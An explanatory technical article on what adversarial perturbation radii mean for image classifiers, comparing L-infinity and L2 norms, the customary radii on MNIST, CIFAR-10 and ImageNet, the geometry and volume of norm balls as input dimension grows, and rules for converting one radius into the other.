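# What an adversarial perturbation radius means across norms and image resolutions

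## What does a perturbation radius measure?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a classifier give the wrong label. Researchers limit the size of such changes to a perturbation radius, usually written ε (epsilon). A radius is always measured in a norm, a rule that turns a long list of changes into one number. The two most common norms are L-infinity, which is the largest change to any single number in the image, and L2, which is the Euclidean length of all the changes together. A paper may call a network robust "at 8/255 in L-infinity" or "at 0.5 in L2".

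The customary radii alone don't reveal which attacker has the most freedom to change an image. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of colour images 32 pixels on a side, researchers usually train at 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes that many networks receive at 224 by 224 pixels, the usual values are 4/255 and 3.0. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, the L-infinity radius halves while the L2 radius grows sixfold. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) has a similar mismatch within a single set of experiments. Its L-infinity radii run from 1/255 to 8/255 on every dataset, but its L2 radii are 4, 8 and 12 for images at 224 pixels and 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 for CIFAR-10, although the networks are labelled 4, 8 and 12 in both cases.

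### Images, norms and balls

For a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. Each number, or input value, gives the brightness of one pixel in one colour channel on a scale from 0 to 1. The length of the list is the input dimension, *d*. A greyscale image of a handwritten digit from MNIST has 28 × 28 = 784 input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 because it has three colour channels. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288, a 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 150,528 (49 times as many as CIFAR-10), and a 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432.

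A perturbation δ is another list of *d* numbers, which the attacker adds to the image value by value. The two norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}.$$

If an attacker changes a three-value image from (0.20, 0.50, 0.90) to (0.23, 0.46, 0.90), the perturbation is (0.03, −0.04, 0). Its L-infinity norm is 0.04, the largest absolute value among its entries. Its L2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. The perturbation (0.04, 0.04, −0.04) has the same L-infinity norm, but its L2 norm is √0.0048, or about 0.069. The perturbation (0.05, 0, 0), which changes only one value, has a norm of 0.05 under both definitions.

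The ball of a given radius is the set of all perturbations whose norm does not exceed it. The L-infinity ball of radius 0.04 contains (0.04, 0.04, −0.04) and excludes (0.05, 0, 0). The L2 ball of radius 0.05 excludes the first and contains the second, so neither ball lies inside the other. The L-infinity ball is a cube that limits each input value separately, so leaving one value unchanged does not let an attacker change the others more. The L2 ball is round and limits all the values jointly, so an attacker can concentrate the perturbation on a single value or spread it thinly over the whole image. With three values, these two balls have almost the same volume, but with thousands of values, the balls at commonly used radii differ enormously in size.

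An L-infinity radius limits how much each value in an image can change. Ordinary image files store brightness in levels from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, lets an attacker raise or lower every value by up to eight levels. An L2 radius is harder to interpret because it limits the combined change across all values. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.5 permits a change of half the full brightness range to one value, or a far smaller change to all 3,072.

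In either norm, the ball stands in for the set of changes that leave an image looking the same, which is harder to define. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov et al., 2017) aims for an allowed set that captures perceptual similarity, and calls for richer notions of similarity than the L-infinity ball. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) relies on radii small enough that an image should keep its true label anywhere in the ball, and treats robustness to such perturbations as necessary but not sufficient.

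In L-infinity, this requirement caps the radius regardless of image size. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey. In L2, the cap depends on the number of values in the image. When the same researchers attacked their MNIST network at an L2 radius of 4.5, they judged the perturbations large enough to confuse a person, yet the training settings listed above for 224-pixel images include L2 radii of 8 and 12.

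### Training and testing inside a ball

Adversarial training means training a network on perturbations from within the ball that raise its loss as much as possible. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here *x* is an image with label *y*, θ is the network's weights, and *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the perturbation in the ball that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues) uses the same objective with an L2 ball, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) states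 it for a general norm.

The radius appears in the formula only as the boundary of the inner search. Within one norm, a larger ball contains every smaller one, so for fixed weights, increasing ε cannot lower the inner maximum. This is not guaranteed when the two radii are measured in different norms.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point in the ball. It then repeatedly computes how the loss responds to each input value, takes a small step that raises the loss, and moves back into the ball if the step left it. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of two brightness levels each within a radius of eight levels, then trained the network on the perturbed images instead of the originals.

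Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly when an attacker perturbs every test image within the ball. The clean-accuracy drop is the clean accuracy of a comparable, ordinarily trained network minus that of the adversarially trained one. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, a wide network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% with ordinary training. With adversarial training, its clean accuracy was 87.3%, a drop of 7.9 percentage points, and its robust accuracy was 45.8% against a 20-step attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports this difference for 186 models with the sign reversed, so a loss of accuracy appears as a negative gap. The gap is wider when the ordinary model is the best on record than when it is one with a matching architecture.

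A robust accuracy should also be reported with its test radius, which may differ from the training radius. MadryLab, Aleksander Mądry's research group, trained a CIFAR-10 network at an L2 radius of 0.5 and attacked it at several L2 radii with 100 steps of PGD. Its accuracy was 90.83% on clean images, 82.31% at a radius of 0.25, 70.11% at 0.5, 40.22% at 1.0 and 4.97% at 2.0.

Measured robust accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack. It is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss harmful perturbations. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, now a standard set of four attacks, to tighten that bound. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. A third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the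 label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the network's output scores, so it can succeed where misleading gradients cause the other attacks to fail. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without tuning it to any of them. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. Robust accuracy for MadryLab's CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 fell from 53.29% to 49.25%. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark and applies it at several L-infinity radii.

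RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues test the submitted models themselves, at one fixed radius for each dataset and norm. They exclude networks with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at test time, because these features can make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust. On ImageNet they use a fixed sample of 5,000 images and let each model choose its own input resolution. They use a radius of 4/255 at every resolution, reasoning that an L-infinity limit applies to each input value independently. This does not establish whether the attack is equally hard to resist at every resolution.

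### The customary radii

The table gives radii for input values between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | *d* | L-infinity | L2 | Source of the convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | – | Mądry and colleagues trained at 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 0.5 | Mądry and colleagues trained at 8/255; Croce and colleagues took 0.5 from earlier literature |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 3,072 | 8/255 | 0.5 | Croce and colleagues use the CIFAR-10 values |
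| ImageNet, 224 pixels | 150,528 | 4/255 | 3.0 | MadryLab released models at both radii |

The history of these values is only partly documented. According to Croce and colleagues, researchers commonly tested new L-infinity attacks on the public MNIST and CIFAR-10 models from Mądry's group and one other group. This probably helped make 0.3 and 8/255 the standard radii. The L2 radius for CIFAR-10 seems to have been chosen from several available values. MadryLab released networks at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and the documentation for its *robustness package* uses 0.5 in its worked training example. Croce and Hein then tested L2 models at 0.5, and RobustBench adopted the same value.

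*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) uses an L2 radius of 3.0 for ImageNet training, with seven PGD steps of size 0.5 and pixel values from 0 to 1. Other researchers adopted the released models, along with their radii. For example, *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021) uses ImageNet networks originally from the same source, trained at radii of 4/255 and 3.0. Salman and colleagues call models trained at a radius of 3 "highly robust".

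Neither ImageNet value is universal. MadryLab also trained at 8/255, and Singh and colleagues test L2 robustness at a radius of 2. The four RobustBench tracks that Bunzel lists cover L-infinity on all three colour datasets but L2 only on CIFAR-10, so none of them uses the ImageNet L2 radius of 3.0. The requirement that an image keep its true label does not determine any of these values either, because it only sets a maximum.

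### Units

The same radius can be written as different numbers because authors store input values on different scales. Changing the scale from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies both norms by 255, so an L∞ radius of 8/255 becomes 8, and L2 radii of 0.5 and 3.0 become 127.5 and 765. Mądry and colleagues use both scales in one paper, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10. On a common scale, the CIFAR-10 limit per input value is roughly a tenth of the MNIST limit, although the numbers as written make it look about 27 times larger.

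Other ImageNet papers also use brightness levels. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) gives its L-infinity radius relative to an intensity scale of 256. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) trains at L-infinity radii from 1 to 32 and L2 radii from 150 to 4,800. An L-infinity radius of 32 would exceed the whole pixel range if values ran from 0 to 1, so the scale must run to 255. Dividing the L2 radii by 255 gives a range of 0.59 to 18.8, which includes the commonly used radius of 3.0.

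Normalisation causes more trouble, because it often happens inside the code. Many networks subtract the data mean from each input value and divide by the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.25, an L-infinity radius of 8/255 becomes 0.125, and an L2 radius of 3.0 becomes 12, which a reader could mistake for an unusually large radius on the original scale. If the colour channels have different standard deviations, the ball also changes shape. With 0.20 for red and 0.25 for blue, the L-infinity radius of 8/255 becomes 0.157 in red and 0.125 in blue. The L-infinity ball, originally a cube, becomes a box with unequal sides, and no single L-infinity radius describes it on the new scale.

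Some networks standardise each image separately, as Mądry and colleagues did for CIFAR-10. A limit of eight brightness levels then corresponds to a different number for each image. It is 0.31 for a low-contrast image whose values have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.10 for a high-contrast image with a standard deviation of 0.3.

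## How do the diameter and volume of the two balls grow with the number of inputs?

For an input with *d* values between 0 and 1, the Euclidean diameter of an L-infinity ball of fixed radius grows with the square root of *d*, while the diameter of an L2 ball of fixed radius stays the same. The volumes of both balls change far faster with *d*, often by thousands of orders of magnitude, and are a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

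### An inequality between the norms

For any perturbation δ, let *m* be the largest absolute change to a single input value, which is the L-infinity norm. The sum of squared changes includes *m*² as one of its terms, so it is at least *m*². It has *d* terms, none larger than *m*², so it is at most *dm*². Taking square roots gives

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

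The two norms are equal when the attacker changes only one value. The L2 norm reaches √*d* times the L-infinity norm when the attacker changes every value by the same amount, up or down. This factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224-pixel ImageNet image. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) give a longer chain of inequalities that also covers the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. They note that each inequality is tight, meaning that some perturbation reaches equality, so the factor cannot be made smaller.

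These bounds determine when one ball contains the other. An L2 ball of radius ε₂ fits inside an L-infinity ball of radius ε∞ if ε₂ ≤ ε∞, and the L-infinity ball fits inside the L2 ball if ε₂ ≥ √*d* × ε∞. Between those limits, neither contains the other. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p \geq 1$*, state this condition for general pairs of norms and treat it as the non-trivial case, because otherwise robustness in the larger ball implies robustness in the smaller one.

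At the customary radii, neither ball contains the other. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity radius of 8/255, this is true for any L2 radius between 0.031 and 1.74, and the usual L2 radius is 0.5. A perturbation of that length changes each value by 2.3/255 if it is spread evenly. If it is all in one value, it changes that value by 127.5/255, about 16 times the L-infinity limit. On ImageNet at 224 pixels, with an L-infinity radius of 4/255, the range is 0.016 to 6.09, and the usual L2 radius is 3.0. A perturbation of that length changes each value by 2.0/255 if it is spread evenly.

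Where a particular network falls between the two extremes depends on how it uses its inputs. Göpfert and colleagues work this out for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The smallest L2 perturbation that changes the answer has a length equal to the gap between total and threshold divided by the L2 norm of the weights. For L-infinity, the same gap is divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The two distances are equal if only one weight is non-zero, but if all weights have the same size, the L-infinity distance is √*d* times smaller. In that case, a CIFAR-10 classifier that withstands an L2 length of 0.5 withstands only 2.3/255 in L-infinity. The ratio of the two distances is the same at every image for any one linear classifier, but it can differ from image to image if the classifier's boundary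 is curved.

### Diameter

The diameter of a ball is the distance between the two points in it that are farthest apart. In an L-infinity ball, these are opposite corners, such as (−ε, …, −ε) and (ε, …, ε). They differ by 2ε in each of the *d* values, so their L2 distance is 2ε√*d*. An L2 ball has an L2 diameter of 2ε at every *d*. The L-infinity ball's diameter grows only when measured in L2 distance. In L-infinity distance, both balls have a diameter of 2ε at every *d*.

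Each corner of the cube lies at an L2 distance of ε√*d* from the image, which is half the cube's diameter. This distance is 1.74 for the 8/255 ball on CIFAR-10 and 6.09 for the 4/255 ball on ImageNet at 224 pixels, so the ImageNet corners are 3.5 times as far away even though the L-infinity radius is half as large. The centres of the cube's faces, where only one value has changed, lie at a distance of ε.

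Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, show how these corners can make the most robust boundary in L2 differ from the most robust boundary in L-infinity. They place two classes of points on concentric spheres. The most robust L2 boundary is a third sphere midway between them. To find a point on the most robust L-infinity boundary, they rest a cube on the top of the inner sphere and enlarge it until its far corners touch the outer sphere. The cube's centre is then equally far from both classes in L-infinity.

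Because the corners reach so far, the cube must be small when *d* is large, and its centre lies close to the inner sphere. For spheres of radius 1 and 3, by their formula, the centre is 0.87 above the inner sphere in three dimensions and 0.05 above it at *d* = 3,072. The boundary midway between the spheres is 1 from the inner sphere in both cases. A classifier with the best possible L-infinity boundary would therefore have very little L2 robustness on the part of the inner sphere nearest the cube's centre when *d* is large. Real image classes do not lie on concentric spheres, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell expect the best L2 and L-infinity boundaries to differ in most practical problems.

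### Volume

The L-infinity ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε, so its volume is (2ε)<sup>*d*</sup>. The volume of an L2 ball of radius *R* is

$$V_d(R) = \frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d}{2}+1\right)}\,R^d .$$

Here Γ is the Gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. For even *d*, the denominator is the factorial of *d*/2. *volume of n dimensional ball* derives the formula by integrating a bell-shaped function over the whole space in two ways. Treating the integral as a product of *d* one-dimensional integrals gives π<sup>*d*/2</sup>. Adding up thin spherical shells gives the volume of the ball of radius 1 multiplied by Γ(*d*/2 + 1). Equating the two results gives the formula for *R* = 1, and a ball of radius *R* has *R*<sup>*d*</sup> times that volume.

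At a fixed radius, the L2 ball's volume eventually collapses as *d* grows. Adding two input values changes it by a simple factor:

$$V_d(R) = \frac{2\pi R^2}{d}\;V_{d-2}(R).$$

Adding two values to an L2 ball of radius *r* in *d* dimensions multiplies its volume by 2π*r*²/(*d* + 2), a factor that shrinks as *d* grows. At a radius of 3.0, the volume rises until *d* is about 56 and then falls ever faster. At a radius of 0.5, each added pair shrinks the volume from the start, and by *d* = 3,072 a pair multiplies it by about 0.0005. This happens because the radius limits all the changes jointly, so a new value can change only if the others change less. In the cube, each new value multiplies the volume by the same 2ε.

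Brian Hayes's *An Adventure in the Nth Dimension*, in American Scientist, describes a ball inside the smallest cube that holds it. The ball fills 79% of a square, 52% of a three-dimensional cube and 0.25% of a ten-dimensional one. The CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5 gives the same arrangement. An L2 ball of that radius around a uniform mid-grey image touches every face of the cube of all possible images and fills about 10⁻⁴³⁹⁰ of it.

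Such a figure depends on the reference volume. American Scientist's *Multidimensional Mind Benders* (2012), a reader's letter about Hayes's article, questions his use of the unit cube as the standard for comparing volumes across dimensions. The objection matters here because the size of the unit cube depends on the scale of the inputs. If input values run from 0 to 255, the CIFAR-10 ball has a radius of 127.5 and a volume above 10³⁰⁰², and the volume of a ball with that radius grows with *d* until *d* is about 102,000. The ratio between the volumes of two balls in the same dimension does not depend on the scale, since changing it multiplies both volumes by the same factor.

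The following calculations keep the ImageNet radii at 4/255 and 3.0 and vary the image size. The last column gives the L2 ball's volume divided by the L-infinity ball's, with exponents rounded.

| Image side (pixels) | *d* | Diameter of L-infinity ball | Diameter of L2 ball | Volume ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 6 | $10^{2619}$ |
| 64 | 12,288 | 3.48 | 6 | $10^{6782}$ |
| 224 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 6 | $10^{1201}$ |
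| 512 | 786,432 | 27.8 | 6 | $10^{-276058}$ |

At 32 and 64 pixels, the L2 ball contains the whole cube. The ratio of the L2 ball's volume to the cube's peaks when *d* is about 57,000, where adding two more input values shrinks both volumes by the same factor. Beyond that, the L2 ball's volume shrinks faster. At 512 pixels, the cube's volume is larger by a factor so big that it is almost meaningless, although neither radius has changed.

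### Sensitivity to the radius

With the customary CIFAR-10 radii, the L2 ball of 0.5 has about 10⁻⁶⁹⁷ of the volume of the L-infinity ball of 8/255. The L2 attacker is not weaker by anything like that factor, because both volumes grow with the *d*-th power of the radius. A radius 1% larger multiplies the volume by 1.01<sup>*d*</sup>, which is about 2 × 10¹³ at *d* = 3,072 and about 10⁶⁵⁰ at *d* = 150,528. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) give a smaller example of the same compounding in *Mathematics of Data Science*, where 100 points spaced 0.01 apart are enough to cover a line of length 1, but a five-dimensional unit cube needs 10¹⁰ points at the same spacing.

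An attacker gains much less from the extra 1%. Suppose the loss is roughly linear across the ball and rises at a rate *w*ᵢ as input value *i* increases. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the best perturbation in each norm for this case. In L-infinity, the attacker moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, for a total increase of ε times the sum of the |*w*ᵢ|. In L2, the attacker changes each value in proportion to its *w*ᵢ, which increases the loss by ε times the L2 norm of the *w*ᵢ. Increasing the radius by 1% therefore increases the attacker's gain by 1% in either norm and at any *d*. Real losses are not linear, but the attacker still needs only one good perturbation, however many others the ball contains.

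A small change in radius can also reverse which ball has the larger volume. At 224 pixels, the L2 ball of radius 3.0 has about 10¹²⁰¹ times the volume of the 4/255 cube. If the L2 radius is reduced by 2%, to 2.94, the ball has about 10⁻¹¹⁹ times the cube's volume.

Taking the *d*-th root of a volume undoes the compounding. *ANCER* (2021) does this to compare certified regions, where the network's answer provably stays the same. These regions may extend further along some input values than others, so *ANCER* averages the extents into a "proxy radius" by multiplying them together and taking the *d*-th root. For the customary pairs of radii, the *d*-th root turns the volume ratio of 10⁻⁶⁹⁷ on CIFAR-10 into 0.59 and the ratio of 10¹²⁰¹ on ImageNet into 1.02. These are ratios of linear size and are much easier to interpret. Some researchers choose radii that make this ratio equal to 1. *Robust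 Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) does so on CIFAR-10, with 0.03 in L-infinity and 0.8 in L2.

### Where the volume lies

Most of a high-dimensional cube's volume lies far from its centre, towards the corners. If each input's change is drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, its average square is ε²/3, so the perturbation's L2 length is close to ε√(*d*/3), about 58% of the distance to a corner. The standard deviation of that length is only about 0.26ε, however large *d* is. In the L∞ ball of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a random perturbation has an L2 length of 1.00, give or take 0.01. That is 32 times the distance to the centre of a face and twice the usual L2 radius of 0.5, so practically none of the cube's volume lies inside the L2 ball.

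The overlap is quite different when measured as a share of the L2 ball. Nearly all of that ball's volume lies just under its surface. At *d* = 3,072, only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of it is deeper than 1% of the radius. A random point in the ball therefore has an L2 length close to the radius, spread thinly over the values. On CIFAR-10, an average of about 1.5 of the 3,072 values change by more than 8/255, and roughly one point in five stays within the L-infinity limit everywhere. At 224 pixels, about 4% of the values in a random point of the L2 ball of radius 3.0 change by more than 4/255, so practically none of these points lies in the L-infinity cube. A random point of the cube has an L2 length of 3.51, so it falls outside the L2 ball too, even though that ball has the larger volume.

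Araujo and colleagues ran L-infinity PGD, the step-by-step attack, on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 0.031. The resulting perturbations had an average L2 length of 1.4 against an ordinary network and 1.64 against one trained on L2 perturbations. A random point in the L-infinity ball would have a length of 0.99, and they give 1.71 for a corner. The attack's perturbations ended much closer to the corners than random points would, as the linear calculation suggests.

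Their L2 attack changed some values much more than others. The perturbations had an average length of 0.83, which would be 0.015 per value if spread evenly. The largest single change averaged 0.075 against the ordinary network and 0.2, or 51 brightness levels, against a network trained on L-infinity perturbations. None of these perturbations fell inside the L-infinity ball. Random sampling is therefore a poor guide to how much the useful parts of the two balls overlap.

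### The limits at 0 and 1

An attacked image must still be valid, with every value between 0 and 1, so the attacker can use only the part of the ball inside the cube of valid images. Croce and Hein call this part the "effective threat model" in *Mind the Box*.

In the L-infinity ball, an input value of exactly 0 can only increase and a value of exactly 1 can only decrease, so each loses half its range. If 300 values of a CIFAR-10 image are at these extremes and the rest are well away from 0 and 1, the ball's usable volume falls by a factor of 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The L2 ball of radius 0.5 loses almost exactly the same proportion, because it is also symmetric between increases and decreases.

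The attacker's reach shrinks much less than the volume. For any L-infinity radius ε up to 0.5, every value can still move by the full ε in at least one direction. So at least one corner at an L2 distance of ε√*d* always remains available, although it may not be the one that raises the loss most. Around an all-black image, the usable region has a diameter of ε√*d* instead of 2ε√*d*.

In L2, the limits mainly restrict how far an attacker can concentrate a perturbation. They hardly matter on CIFAR-10, because any single value can move by the whole radius of 0.5 in at least one direction. On ImageNet, no value can move by more than 1, so an attacker must change at least nine values to use the whole radius of 3.0. Around a mid-grey image, where each value can move by only 0.5, the minimum is 36.

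Croce and Hein find that the limits on pixel values have the strongest effect in L1, where they use a radius of 12 on CIFAR-10. Without the limits, the step that raises a linear loss fastest puts the whole change into one value, which would have to move by 12 times the full brightness range. With them, the best step for a random image changes more than 24 values on average. Earlier L1 attacks moved a perturbation back into the ball and then clipped the image to valid values, which put part of the permitted region out of reach and weakened the attacks. Croce and Hein show that finding the nearest point that is both in the ball and a valid image takes essentially no longer.

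The trimmed L-infinity ball is still a box, so its volume is the product of the widths of the ranges left for each input. A trimmed L2 ball has no such simple formula. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) compares certified regions by their volume inside the cube of valid images. It calls the exact calculation for its own regions "highly nontrivial" and uses a lower bound instead.

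## Which L2 radius corresponds to a given L-infinity radius?

The L2 radius that corresponds to a given L-infinity radius depends on which property the conversion rule keeps equal between the two norms, such as the volume of the ball or the damage to the loss. For an L-infinity radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the main rules give L2 radii from 0.84 to 1.74, all larger than the customary 0.5.

Most of the rules have the same form,

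$$\varepsilon_2 = c\,\sqrt{d}\;\varepsilon_\infty ,$$

and differ only in the constant *c*. At *c* = 1, the L2 ball is the smallest one that contains the whole L-infinity ball. At *c* = 1/√*d*, it is the largest one that fits inside.

### Equal volume

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proposed comparing the norms at radii that give both balls the same volume. Equating the two volume formulas and taking the *d*-th root gives

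$$\varepsilon_2 = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac{d}{2}+1\right)^{1/d}\varepsilon_\infty \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi e}}\,\sqrt{d}\;\varepsilon_\infty \;\approx\; 0.484\,\sqrt{d}\;\varepsilon_\infty .$$

At *d* = 3,072 the approximation is within 0.2% of the exact value.

The proposal was a reply to Ian Goodfellow's comparison of the two norms on MNIST. Goodfellow argued that an L2 ball of radius 3.96 can contain both a natural 3 and a natural 7, so it cannot guarantee that an image keeps its label. He then divided 3.96 by √784 = 28 to get an L-infinity radius of about 0.14, found that this ball did not allow the change of class, and concluded that L-infinity was the better norm. Fawzi and colleagues objected that the L-infinity ball, a cube, lies entirely inside the L2 ball and fills only a tiny part of it, so the L2 ball was bound to contain more problematic images. Using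 the same number for both radii has the opposite bias, because the L2 ball then lies inside the cube. Matching the volumes in Goodfellow's example gives an L-infinity radius of about 0.3 instead of 0.14.

Fawzi and colleagues still expected L-infinity to suit MNIST better, since its pixels are nearly all black or white. They also built an example that favors L2, a set of sports-ball pictures in which no two images differ by more than 0.11 at any pixel. An L-infinity ball of that radius lets an attacker turn a basketball into a football, but the L2 ball of equal volume around the basketball picture does not contain the football picture. They concluded that the best norm depends on the application.

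The equal-volume rule has two weaknesses. Volume measures how many perturbations are available, but an attacker needs only one that works. The rule can also produce an L2 radius too large for images to keep their labels. For the usual MNIST radius of 0.3, it gives 4.09, larger than the 3.96 in Goodfellow's example.

### The 36/255 radius

An L2 radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 comes from an attempt to match volumes. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, trained networks for which they could prove that no perturbation within a given ball changes the answer. Most of their experiments used L-infinity. For L2, they chose radii with the formula

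$$\varepsilon_2 = \sqrt{\frac{d}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon_\infty ,$$

which they describe as an overapproximation within a constant factor. Its constant is 0.564, about 17% above the equal-volume value. On MNIST it converts an L-infinity radius of 0.1 to 1.58, where exact matching gives 1.36. On CIFAR-10 they report 36/255 as the equivalent of 2/255.

The formula gives that result only if *d* is the number of pixels. With *d* = 32 × 32 = 1,024, the L2 radius is 36.1/255. With *d* = 3,072, the number of input values, it is 62.5/255. The appendix does not state *d*, so the close match only suggests that Wong and colleagues did not count the three colour channels separately. Their MNIST radius cannot be used to check this, because a greyscale image has one input value per pixel.

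An L2 ball needs a radius of 53.7/255 to have the same volume as the L-infinity cube of radius 2/255. A ball of radius 36/255 has two-thirds of that radius and about 10⁻⁵³⁴ of the cube's volume. On larger images, the same L2 radius corresponds to a smaller L-infinity radius. At 224×224 pixels, an L2 ball of radius 36/255 has the same volume as an L-infinity ball of radius 0.19/255, about a fifth of one brightness level.

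The results of Wong and colleagues show that a ball's volume is a poor guide to how hard its attacks are to resist. On MNIST, their lowest robust error, meaning the share of test images for which they could not prove a correct answer throughout the ball, was 3.1% in L-infinity and 24.4% in L2. On CIFAR-10, it was 36.4% in L-infinity and 41.4% in L2, even though the L2 ball was far smaller by volume. Some of this error may come from looseness in the proofs rather than from the difficulty of resisting the attacks.

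### Equal change per value

If every input value changes by about the same amount *a*, the L2 norm of the perturbation is about *a*√*d*. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, use this to convert an L-infinity radius to any L*p* norm:

$$\varepsilon_p = \varepsilon_\infty\, d^{1/p}.$$

For L2, this means *c* = 1, so 8/255 on CIFAR-10 becomes 1.74 and 4/255 on ImageNet at 224 pixels becomes 6.09.

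They show that this scaling also preserves the average signal-to-noise ratio, which is the L2 norm of the image divided by the L2 norm of the perturbation. The scaling could therefore correspond to a constant threshold of human perception, although they regard finding a norm that truly reflects perception as a separate project.

If an image has a root-mean-square brightness (the square root of the average squared input value) of 0.5, changing every value by 8/255 makes the image's L2 norm 16 times the perturbation's, at any image size. At 4/255 the ratio is 32. A perturbation that uses the whole customary L2 radius gives a ratio of 55 on CIFAR-10 and 65 on ImageNet. By this measure, the customary L2 perturbations are fainter than the L-infinity ones and more alike across the two datasets.

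The rule's weakness is that it makes the L2 attacker strictly more powerful. The converted L2 ball contains every perturbation in the cube, and on CIFAR-10 it has about 10⁹⁶⁶ times the cube's volume. The converted radius there, 1.74, is just enough to turn one black pixel white, while the L-infinity attacker cannot change any value by more than eight brightness levels. On MNIST, the rule converts 0.3 to 8.4, more than twice the radius at which Goodfellow found a 3 and a 7 in the same ball.

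### Equal harm to the loss

Another rule equates the damage that the two attackers can do to a given network. The gradient *g* lists how fast the loss rises with each input value. For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by about the sum of the products *g*ᵢδᵢ. The dual norm of the gradient is the largest value this sum can reach when δ has norm 1:

$$\|g\|_{*} = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1}\; \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

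Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, to first order, an attack of radius ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm. For an L*p* attack, the dual norm is the L*q* norm with 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1. The dual of L-infinity is therefore L1, the sum of absolute values, while L2 is its own dual. The two attacks do equal harm when

$$\varepsilon_2 = \varepsilon_\infty\,\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}.$$

If a three-value image has a loss gradient of (3, −4, 0), with L1 norm 7 and L2 norm 5, an L-infinity radius of 0.05 corresponds to an L2 radius of 0.05 × 7/5 = 0.07. The L-infinity attacker moves the first two values by 0.05 each and raises the loss by 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35. The L2 attacker's best perturbation is (0.042, −0.056, 0), which also raises the loss by 0.35.

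The exchange rate depends on how evenly the gradient is spread. As with the distances for a linear classifier, it ranges from 1, when only one entry is non-zero, to √*d*, when all entries are the same size. In the latter case, the rule gives the same radius as equal change per value. If the entries look like independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the rate is close to √(2/π) × √*d*, or 0.798√*d*, and an L-infinity radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an L2 radius of 1.39. The customary CIFAR-10 radii would do equal harm if the gradient were spread evenly over 254 of the 3,072 values and were zero elsewhere. For the customary ImageNet radii, it would have to be spread evenly over about 36,600 values, or 24% of the image.

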